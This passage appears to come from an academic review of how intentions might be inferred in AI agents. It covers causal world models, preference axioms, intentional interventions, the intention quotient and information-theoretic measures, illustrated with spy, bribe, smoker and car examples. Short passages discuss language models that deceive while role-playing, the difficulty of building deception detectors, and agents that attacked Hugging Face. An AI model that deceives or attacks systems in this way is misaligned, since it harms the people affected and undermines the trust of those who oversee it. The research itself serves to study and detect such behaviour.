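- the model contains definite equations, and so implies what would have happened in the same setting under another action;
- an observer can find out what those equations are.

### What an adaptable agent must know

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) provides good support for the claim that capable agents have causal models. It considers an agent that must cope with a wide range of changes to its environment and knows which change has occurred. A change might set a variable to a constant, shift it or flip it, or do one of these with some probability. If the agent chooses optimally under every such change, its choices almost always determine the causal graph and all the probabilities that matter to its utility. If its choices are slightly worse than optimal, an observer can still recover an approximate model, though it may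 miss weak causal links.

An agent's choices can reveal the probabilities it assigns to events. Suppose an agent bets on whether it will rain and wins 1 if it is right. We tell it that somebody will make it rain with probability q, and that otherwise the weather will take its course. If the agent bets on dry weather when q is small and switches to rain when q reaches 0.375, it must think that rain and dry weather are equally likely at that point. It therefore gives natural rain a probability of 0.2, because 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5. Repeating the test with the humidity set to different values would show how the agent thinks rain depends on humidity. In their proof, Richens and Everitt similarly look for the mixtures of changes at which the agent's best choice switches.

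Richens and Everitt recover a *causal Bayesian network*, which consists of a graph and the probability of each variable given its direct causes. This is enough to answer any question about interventions, the second level of Pearl's hierarchy, but in general not questions about counterfactuals, the third level, because the network contains no structural equations. They suggest that capable agents must have learned models that can support formal definitions of harm, deception and intent. A causal Bayesian network does support Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test for whether an action was intended, but in general it does not support their test for whether the agent intended to affect an outcome, which needs a nested counterfactual.

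The theorem assumes that the experimenter can change every common cause, including where the mines lie, which is enough to tell the two spies in the submarine example apart. Suppose again that choosing D=1 lowers each spy's utility by 0.1. The experimenter announces that the mines are on side 0 and that the submarine will go there whatever the spy does. The spy who thinks it steers the submarine now expects a hit either way, so it chooses D=0 and avoids the 0.1 loss. The spy who thinks it controls the mines still chooses D=1, because it expects D=0 to move them away.

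The bribe case is harder, because the two versions predict the same results for every experiment on variables other than the background factor E. An agent that chooses optimally under any change to the convoy's harbour or the raiders' destination will make the same choices whichever version it believes. Richens and Everitt also prove that a causal Bayesian network that includes every common cause is enough to find the optimal policy under any intervention of this kind. An agent can therefore be perfectly adaptable in their sense without any belief about whether the convoy would have used the same harbour if the spy had not paid.

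Their theorem covers only tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't affect its environment, such as diagnosis. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions do affect their environment, as the spy's do. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) also concerns robust decisions under uncertainty. Less demanding tasks may not require much of a model. According to *General agents contain world models* (2025), an optimal agent concerned only with the immediate step doesn't need to learn how its actions change the state of its environment.

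### Two models of the same medical AI

An observer who sees an agent in only one environment may not even learn its interventional beliefs. Bellot and colleagues show this with the medical AI mentioned earlier, which chooses between two treatments. The AI is grounded, so its predictions about each treatment are correct for ordinary patients. The researchers ask which treatment it would choose for patients who also take a second drug, which sets their blood pressure to level 1. They construct two internal models that fit the ordinary patients perfectly.

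| Probability of success | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, both models | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Blood pressure set to 1, first model | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Blood pressure set to 1, second model | 0.8 | 0.4 |

An AI with the first model would choose treatment 1 for the new patients, and an AI with the second would choose treatment 0.

Bellot and colleagues call an AI *weakly predictable* in a new environment if an observer can exclude at least one of its possible decisions. Their first theorem gives the exact condition for this when the new environment fixes some variables at stated values. In the example, 40% of ordinary patients already have blood pressure at level 1, so the second drug changes nothing for them. All of them do well on treatment 1, and half do well on treatment 0. The observer knows nothing about how the other 60% would respond once the drug changes their blood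 pressure. Treatment 1 could therefore succeed for 40% to 100% of patients, and treatment 0 for 20% to 80%. An observer can exclude a treatment only if its best case is worse than the other's worst case. These ranges overlap, so the AI isn't weakly predictable.

The gap in this example is easier to close than the one in the bribe example, because an experimenter could give the AI some patients who take the second drug and see which treatment it chooses. Bellot and colleagues also prove that the bounds can tighten if the AI is grounded in several environments. If the observer knows only that something about blood pressure will change, the observer can't rule out any decision.

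### Perceived unfairness and harm

Bellot and colleagues also say in their introduction that behaviour can't show that an AI believes its decisions are unfair or harmful, but their theorems support this more strongly for unfairness than for harm.

Their measure of unfairness compares the utility the AI expects from a decision about a person with the utility it would expect if that person had belonged to another group. Utility lies between 0 and 1, so if the AI expects 0.5 for people in group 0, the difference could be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5. Zero is always inside the range, so an observer can never conclude that the AI "intends" to be unfair or that it is close to being fair.

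If there were only two groups, a further experiment would change this. Suppose that half of the people belong to each group, that the AI expects 0.7 for group 1, and that it correctly expects an average of 0.65 if everyone were put in group 1. People already in group 1 contribute 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 to this average, so the others must contribute 0.3, or 0.6 each. The AI therefore believes that the others would do better by 0.1 if they belonged to group 1. This calculation uses a formula from Bellot and colleagues' proof. For many attributes, such as ethnicity, it is hard to say what such an experiment would be.

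Their measure of harm is the probability that a person would have done well under a default decision but does badly under the one the AI makes. The theorem gives a range for this probability, but the printed formula can't be right, because it gives a harm of 1 when both decisions always succeed and nobody is worse off. It appears to bound the probability that both decisions succeed. The correct lower bound is the default's success rate minus the chosen decision's, or zero if this is negative. The correct upper bound is the smaller of the default's success rate and the chosen decision's failure rate. If the default succeeds 50% of the time and the chosen decision 60%, the AI may believe that it harms anywhere from none to 40% of people.

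More trials of the two decisions won't narrow this range, because each person receives only one of them. Intending to affect an outcome is more like harm than unfairness in this respect, because the convoy also makes each voyage either with the bribe or without it.

### Preferences that reveal equations

Halpern and Piermont (2024), in *Subjective Causality*, do recover equations from choices. They consider an agent with preferences between interventions, including conditional ones such as "if the interest rate is 5%, borrow a million dollars". The condition may mention background factors.

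The agent's indifference between interventions reveals its causal beliefs. If in some setting the agent doesn't care whether somebody sets only Y or sets Y and also sets Z to 1, the simplest explanation is that it expects Z to be 1 anyway once Y is set. Halpern and Piermont prove that if an agent's preferences satisfy five axioms, it acts as if it maximises expected utility in some structural causal model. One axiom excludes causal loops, and another excludes uncertainty about the equations. A spy who is unsure which version of the bribe is true would therefore have to treat which version is true as another background factor.

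The observer can identify a single model if the preferences also satisfy *strong definiteness*. This requires that, for every intervention and every other variable, there is exactly one value the agent wouldn't mind having imposed as well. The condition fails when the agent is indifferent between different outcomes, and several models may then fit the same preferences.

The bribe violates strong definiteness. A bribed harbour master sends the raiders wherever the convoy is, so the spy wouldn't mind if somebody also sent the convoy to harbour 0 or to harbour 1. This choice therefore doesn't reveal which version the spy believes, even though the versions differ on which harbour the convoy would use. Halpern and Piermont state their condition as necessary for identifying the model, but in this example a less direct choice identifies it.

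In some settings, the convoy would use harbour 1 if the spy didn't pay. If the spy pays in one of these settings and the experimenter sends the raiders to harbour 1, whether the spy also wants the experimenter to send the convoy there depends on which version it believes. If it believes version A, it doesn't care, because the convoy would be there anyway. If it believes version B, it expects the bribe to have moved the convoy to harbour 0, so it wants the experimenter to move it back.

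Preferences can therefore reveal counterfactual beliefs, but only if the choices involve counterfactuals. Nobody could carry out this offer on an ordinary voyage, because nobody can tell whether the convoy would have used harbour 1 without the bribe. The spy could only say what it would choose if the offer could be carried out. An agent in a simulator could face the choice for real, since the experimenter can first run the same episode without the bribe. *Subjective Causality in Choice* (2021) uses more ordinary choices, made after the agent has seen different sets of data, but represents the agent's beliefs by a causal graph, which is the same for versions A and B.

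### An agent without counterfactual beliefs

Suppose we train an agent in the bribe scenario and in every variation of it that experiments can produce, and reward it only for predicting the results correctly and acting well on them. All the agent needs to know about the convoy is that the convoy uses harbour 1 with probability 0.6 after a bribe and 0.4 otherwise. The agent gains no reward from also having a belief about whether the same convoy would have used a different harbour if the bribe decision had been different.

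One conclusion is that such an agent has no determinate intention about the convoy's harbour. The inequality in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition requires a nested counterfactual that a table of probabilities doesn't contain, so the definition can't be applied to the harbour.

Even if an agent simulates the convoy using equations, its predictions don't determine which equations it uses. Suppose it draws a random number between 0 and 1 and, without a bribe, imagines the convoy at harbour 1 if the number is below 0.4. With a bribe, it could imagine the convoy there if the number is below 0.6, so that the bribe changes the harbour for 20% of the numbers, as in version A. It could also imagine the convoy there if the number is above 0.4, so that the bribe always changes the harbour, as in version B. Both programs make the same predictions. It is hard to believe that the spy intended to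 move the convoy because a programmer, or a training process, happened to choose "above" instead of "below".

However, agents can have counterfactual beliefs that they were never rewarded for. Most people think that a tossed coin would have landed the same way if they had called tails instead of heads. No single toss can confirm this, but it follows from a general belief that calling doesn't affect coins. An AI system might similarly learn from other situations how harbour masters and convoys work, and apply this to the bribe. Language models also learn from text in which people often discuss what would have happened. The assumption that an agent is rewarded only for interventional predictions may therefore fit a simple trained agent better than a language model.

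The alternative is to say that an agent intended something only if this is true in every model that fits its behaviour, which is how Bellot and colleagues treat decisions. The earlier verdicts on the cheap bribe and on the convoy that rarely changes its plans already meet this standard. Applied to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the rule also settles part of the cases that experiments left open:

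| Case | Intended in every model that fits | Intended in some models only |
|---|---|---|
| Submarine | The hit | The heading |
| Bribe costing 0.3 | The raiders' destination | The convoy's harbour |

The rule has an awkward consequence. In the example where users watch addictive material 60% of the time and a comedy 50% of the time, the app intentionally caused at least one viewing in six in every model that fits. But for any particular viewing, there is a model in which the user would have watched anyway. The rule therefore implies that the app intentionally caused some of the viewings but did not intentionally cause any particular one. This is tolerable if the rule describes what an observer can assert, but stranger if it is supposed to describe the app's intentions.

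The rule is also lenient towards the agent. If the observer has seen an AI only in its ordinary environment, the rule can never imply that the AI intends to be unfair, because some model without unfairness always fits. This leniency may be appropriate for punishing the agent or its developer. Someone deciding whether to deploy the AI would care more about whether it has a harmful intention in *any* model that fits.

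If the agent really has no counterfactual beliefs, both views leave the same questions unanswered. They disagree about an agent like the spy, who believes it is steering the submarine. An observer who has seen only the spy's choices between D=0 and D=1 would have to say that nothing shows the spy intended the heading. But the spy could explain how it thinks its signal works, and answering questions is also behaviour. The rule is therefore more plausible if a model has to fit everything the agent would do and say, including its answers to questions about what would have happened.

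### Asking the agent and looking inside it

An agent's answers about counterfactuals can be checked against its other beliefs. An investigator could ask the bribing spy how likely it is that the convoy would have used the same harbour without the bribe. The spy's interventional beliefs imply an answer between 0 and 0.8, so an answer of 0.95 would show that it wasn't reporting a coherent model. If the answer is 0.8, the spy should agree to keep its money if the raiders will go where they would have gone after a bribe, because that deal is worth 0.8 to it and the bribe only 0.7. If the answer is 0.5, it should refuse.

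Passing these checks would show that the agent can reason consistently about the counterfactual, but not that the belief existed before anybody asked. A system that knew only the probabilities could choose an answer when it heard the question and stick to it afterwards. The introspection experiments described earlier are a reason for caution, because planting a concept led models to claim that a word had been intentional. An investigator should at least ask in several ways and in separate conversations. If the answer varied with the wording, that would suggest the model had no settled belief.

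Smith and colleagues describe a further difficulty with language models, which readily play roles. If a prompt puts a model in a fictional scenario and it deceives somebody, the model may be trying to deceive or may only be doing what the character would do. Similarly, a model told it is a spy may answer questions about its beliefs with the counterfactual beliefs of a plausible spy, and these needn't be the beliefs that guide its choices elsewhere. Smith and colleagues think that asking a model follow-up questions, such as whether it has just lied, faces many of the same problems as examining its internal activity.

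Examining an agent's internal activity can still provide evidence that its choices do not. Richens and Everitt discuss an experiment by Li and colleagues on a language model that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The researchers found a representation of the board inside the model. When they altered it, the model's predictions changed to match the altered board, even for positions unlike those in its training. So the model used this representation to make its predictions.

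But Othello involves no chance, so a representation of the rules and the position is enough to determine what would have happened after a different move. To settle the bribe case, an investigator would have to find a representation of the convoy's unknown circumstances that the system uses for both actions. Changing that representation should then change the system's predictions both with and without the bribe, in the combinations that one version implies. Even this might only detect the equivalent of "above" or "below" in the simulation, unless the same representation also influenced what the system said and chose when a counterfactual mattered.

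Smith and colleagues point out that nobody can assess a deception detector without clear examples of both deception and honesty. It may be possible to make similarly clear examples of counterfactual beliefs. A simulator can replay each episode with and without the bribe, so a developer could train one system to predict both results in a world that follows version A, and another to do so in a world that follows version B. An investigator could then test whether an inspection method can tell the two systems apart. This would be only a partial check, because Smith and colleagues expect the beliefs of specially trained models to be about as hard to establish as those of ordinary ones. Training on replayed pairs also gives a system a reason to form the belief in question, and an ordinary system may never have had such a reason.

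## Later definitions of intention

The definitions of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner and of Ward and colleagues cannot be applied to an agent that has no beliefs about what would have happened in the same setting. Several newer definitions avoid the nested counterfactual that causes this problem, but most of them distinguish less clearly between aims and side effects.

### Acting on what would have happened otherwise

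Compagno and Zennaro (2026), in *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions*, define intention without utility. An ordinary intervention sets a variable X to a constant. In an *intentional intervention*, the agent sets X by a rule that depends on the value that Y, an effect of X, would have had without the intervention. Y is the agent's goal. Their *structural final model* joins two copies of the causal model, one without the agent's action and one with it, that share the same background factors. An observer sees only the copy with the action.

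The approach goes back to the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. Compagno (2024), in *A Counterfactual View of Intention*, objects that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition assumes agents maximise utility. He wants to infer people's aims from their behaviour, however irrational it may be.

One of the 2026 paper's simulations concerns a heater. The weather is warm half the time, and if nobody intervenes, the heater is on half the time whatever the weather, which gives four equally likely settings. Either warm weather or the heater is enough to warm the room. The agent turns the heater on if the room would otherwise be cold and off if it would otherwise be warm.

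| Weather | Heater without the agent | Room without the agent | Heater with the agent | Room with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | Off | Cold | On | Warm |
| Cold | On | Warm | Off | Cold |
| Warm | Off | Warm | Off | Warm |
| Warm | On | Warm | Off | Warm |

With the agent present, the heater depends on the weather, since it is on in half of the cold settings and none of the warm ones. Compagno and Zennaro use unexpected dependencies like this to detect agents. The method assumes that the investigator has the right causal graph, because a heater wired to an outdoor sensor would also depend on the weather. It can also miss an agent who sets the heater exactly as it would have been anyway, because that leaves no trace in the data.

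In the second row of the table, the agent switches off a heater that was keeping the room warm, because its rule depends only on how warm the room would have been and doesn't let it leave the heater alone. The room is cold a quarter of the time with or without the agent. Compagno and Zennaro don't require the rule to be optimal, but it is hard to accept that warmth is the goal of an agent that makes the room no warmer.

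### Finding a smoker's goal by experiment

In their other main example, smoking causes both pleasure and lung damage, and neither affects the other. A graph of this shape is a *simple fork*. Smokers get both effects, so watching them doesn't show which one they smoke for. Compagno's earlier paper separates the two with a pair of counterfactuals: the smoker would quit if cigarettes no longer gave pleasure, but would carry on if cigarettes no longer damaged the lungs.

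Compagno and Zennaro state in Proposition 3 that in a simple fork an experimenter can identify the goal by intervening on the action's effects. The experimenter sets one effect from outside, lets the agent act, and checks whether the action depends on the value chosen. If the action changes with pleasure but not with lung damage, pleasure is the goal.

This works because an effect set from outside has the same value whether or not the agent acts. The agent's rule depends on a counterfactual, the pleasure the smoker would have had without smoking, but here the experimenter knows that value, having chosen it. By trying each value in turn, the experimenter can learn the whole rule. The experiment is a form of constant fixing, which Ward and colleagues used to test for intention in CoinRun, but the definition it tests has no nested counterfactual about the agent's utility.

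However, the rule doesn't describe an ordinary smoker very well. Suppose he normally has no pleasure unless he smokes, and he smokes whenever he would otherwise have none. If the experimenter makes pleasure impossible, he still smokes under the rule, because his choice doesn't depend on whether smoking would help. This contradicts Compagno's first counterfactual, in which the smoker quits.

In a constructed example, the test misses the goal of a smoker who does take account of this. Pleasure is worth 1 to him and a cigarette costs 0.2, so he ordinarily smokes. Smoking lowers his payoff from 1 to 0.8 if pleasure is guaranteed, and from 0 to −0.2 if it is impossible, so he stops in both cases. Comparing only these two cases, as the proof of Proposition 3 does, would suggest that pleasure isn't his goal. The experimenter would also have to compare them with his behaviour when nobody interferes.

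Side effects cause a further difficulty when the action comes in degrees. A smoker who has ten cigarettes a day might have twenty if his lungs were safe. How much he smokes depends on lung damage as well as on pleasure, although he doesn't smoke to damage his lungs. A test based only on whether the action changes would count the damage as intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's inequality would not, since he would have no reason to stop if the damage were certain whether or not he smoked.

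If a person smokes both for pleasure and for company, they may still smoke when one of the two is guaranteed, just as Louis may still act when he wants both people at the table dead and one death is guaranteed. Compagno and Zennaro's definition allows only one goal. They suggest testing every combination of effects, but acknowledge that this would take too long in larger models. In *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models*, Compagno (2024) uses the term *confounding effects* for effects that can make such inferences about intention fail.

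### What the agent has to know

Compagno and Zennaro assume that the agent knows the true causal graph and acts so quickly that the background factors stay the same. If the weather could change while someone was reaching for the switch, the room might already be warm when the heater came on, and the two copies of the model would no longer describe the same setting.

They accept that the first assumption is too strong for complicated systems, where a definition would need to account for the agent's beliefs. For this they cite Halpern and Friedenberg's *Intents in Actions* (International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Law, 2025).

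The submarine models show that knowing the graph isn't enough either. In Model 1 the spy steers the submarine, and in Model 2 the spy decides whether the mines stay where they are. Suppose D=0 means the spy does nothing. Under D=0 the submarine never hits a mine in either model, so the spy's choice of D=1 fits the rule "choose D=1 if there would otherwise be no hit". An experimenter could test whether the spy follows this rule by guaranteeing a hit and seeing whether the spy chooses D=0.

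The heading is not a goal in either model. In Model 2 it isn't an effect of the spy's action, and in Model 1 the spy chooses D=1 whichever way the submarine would otherwise have gone. The definition therefore gives the same result in both models, and an experiment can check that result. But in Model 1, where steering is the only way to get a hit, the definition doesn't count the heading as intended. With only one goal variable, it can't also count the means to that goal as intended.

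The experiment on a simple fork doesn't carry over to the heading, because the heading affects whether there is a hit. Suppose the experimenter sends the submarine to side 0 and the spy follows the same rule.

| | Mines at the start | Hit if the spy does nothing | The spy's choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Side 0 | Yes | D=0 | Hit |
| Model 1 | Side 1 | No | D=1 | Miss |
| Model 2 | Side 0 | No | D=1 | Hit |
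| Model 2 | Side 1 | Yes | D=0 | Hit |

Half the submarines hit a mine in Model 1 and all do in Model 2, so this experiment would tell the models apart, which no experiment on D, O and R could do before. But it changes the spy, who must now know whether a particular submarine would hit a mine without the spy's help in order to follow the rule. That depends on where the mines are, which the original spy can't see and could only guess.

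In the heater example, the agent might have the knowledge it needs, because it can feel how cold the room is before it acts. But in the submarine example, the definition makes the counterfactual observable only by assuming that the agent already knows it.

### The intention quotient

Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), avoids counterfactuals about a single setting. The relevant chapter, which draws on a 2023 paper he wrote with several colleagues, represents the agent's situation as a *Markov decision process*. This model lists the possible states of the world, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action in one state leads to another state. It has no background factors, so it can't represent what would have happened in the same setting.

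The definition compares three probabilities of reaching a given result, such as a collision. P_agent is the probability under the agent's own policy, P_max is the highest that any policy could achieve and P_min is the lowest. Then

agency = P_max − P_min

intention quotient = (P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min).

Agency measures how much the agent could influence the result, and the quotient measures how far the agent used that influence to bring the result about. In a constructed example, a car approaches a pedestrian. The probability of a collision is 0.1 under the best driving, 0.9 under deliberate ramming, and 0.7 under the car's own policy. The car's agency is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and its quotient is (0.7 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.75.

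Cano Córdoba assesses a whole sequence of events by averaging the quotients, weighting each by the agency in that state. Suppose that a moment later the probability of a collision is 0.4 under the best driving, 0.5 under the worst and 0.4 under the car's policy. The agency is now 0.1 and the quotient is 0. The weighted average is (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0)/0.9, or about 0.67, so the late attempt to avoid the pedestrian makes little difference.

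When agency is high, a high quotient is evidence of intention and a low quotient is evidence against it. Whoever is judging sets the thresholds for high and low. Cano Córdoba suggests basing them on the standard of proof, so that a criminal case would need more evidence than a civil one. He claims only to measure evidence, because an agent that acts at random might get a high quotient by chance.

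If the evidence is insufficient, the investigator looks at variations on the incident. In his example, a parked truck hid the pedestrian and a puddle made the road slippery, so the investigator might ask what the car would have done with a clearer view or a drier road. He calls these variations counterfactual scenarios, but they only require running the car's policy in changed conditions, not knowing how the original incident would have turned out.

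All three probabilities are therefore interventional, so an experimenter could in principle estimate each by running a policy many times and counting the results. The quotient is the same in any two models that agree on every experiment, and it doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs or utilities. However, a quotient calculated from the true situation would not reflect an agent's mistakes about that situation, such as those of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

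In both submarine models, the spy's quotient for a hit is 1, because D=1 always leads to a hit and D=0 never does. Every policy gives a heading to side 1 a probability of 1/2, so the agency is 0 and the quotient is 0/0, which is undefined. The method therefore gives no evidence that the spy in Model 1 intended the heading, although the spy did intend it by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition.

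The result also depends on which policies are compared, just as earlier definitions depend on the reference set. Cano Córdoba excludes unrealistic policies, such as stopping a car when nobody is near. Suppose a car's collision probability is 0.19 and the minimum is 0.1. If the comparison includes deliberate ramming, P_max is 0.9 and the quotient is about 0.11. If it includes only normal driving and P_max is 0.2, the quotient is 0.9. Restricting the comparison in this way also lowers the agency from 0.8 to 0.1, which may be too little to support a verdict, but a judge has to decide the threshold.

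### Why the quotient can't exclude side effects

A quotient of 1 means that the agent made a result as probable as it could. An agent that cared only about that result would do the same, but so might an agent that didn't care about it at all. For example, Louis's bomb is certain to kill both Rufus and Sibella, though he wants only Rufus dead. If his only alternative is to do nothing, the agency and the quotient are both 1 for each death.

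Other options can help separate an agent's goal from a side effect. Suppose, extending the example, that Louis could instead poison Rufus's drink, which would be certain to kill Rufus and leave Sibella unharmed. If he chose the poison, the quotient would be 1 for Rufus's death and 0 for Sibella's. Variations on an incident could therefore be informative if some gave the agent a way to reach its goal without the side effect.

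But if the poison works only 90% of the time, Louis will choose the bomb, which is worth 100 to him, over the poison, which is worth 90. The quotient for Sibella's death is then 1, even though he had an option that would have spared her. Her death is still a side effect under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, but only because that definition includes his utilities, which the quotient leaves out.

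Cano Córdoba also defines an agent as *committed* to a result if, from some point on, its quotient stays high for as long as the result is possible but not yet assured. This distinguishes a persistent effort from a single suspicious choice, but not Rufus's death from Sibella's, because the bomb makes progress towards both at every step. It also doesn't distinguish a means from a side effect that always occurs with it.

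### Degrees of intention without goals

Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, in *The structure of intentional action*, give up experiments as well as counterfactuals. They measure how intentional an agent's actions are from a record of events and actions, using five features taken from neuroscience:

- **Conflict:** the agent's next action is hard to predict from current events.
- **Control:** the agent takes actions that events made less likely.
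- **Memory:** past actions help to predict the next one.
- **Endogeny:** no single event predicts the next action by itself.
- **Complexity:** events predict the action when taken together.

They define each feature with a measure from information theory. For instance, conflict is the uncertainty about the next action that remains once the current events are known. Intentional action is a region in which all five features are present to a sufficient degree. All the measures belong to the lowest level of Pearl's hierarchy, observation, so two models that produce the same record get the same scores.

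The submarine spies also get the same scores, and the scores are low. If a spy chooses D=1 on every voyage, there is no uncertainty about its action, so conflict, control, memory and complexity are all zero and only endogeny is satisfied. An agent that pursues one goal by the same successful method every time therefore gets the same scores as a machine with a single output. Pandžić and colleagues designed the measures for agents with more varied behaviour, but sticking to one plan is hardly evidence that an action was unintentional.

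For some of the features, having more of one can also mean having less of another. Suppose an agent acts only when exactly one of two signals is on, and each signal is on half the time, independently of the other. Neither signal alone predicts the action, but the two together determine it, so complexity is at its maximum. Knowing both signals also leaves no uncertainty about the action, so conflict is zero.

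Pandžić and colleagues have not yet tested the measures. They expect an artificial agent that plans with a model of its environment to score higher on memory, endogeny and complexity than one that merely reacts. Even if they are right, the scores would not identify what the agent was aiming at, because the definition is largely neutral about the content of goals. The results of an action enter the record only as later events that might influence later actions. Louis's bombing would get one set of scores for the action as a whole, and these would not distinguish Rufus's death from Sibella's.
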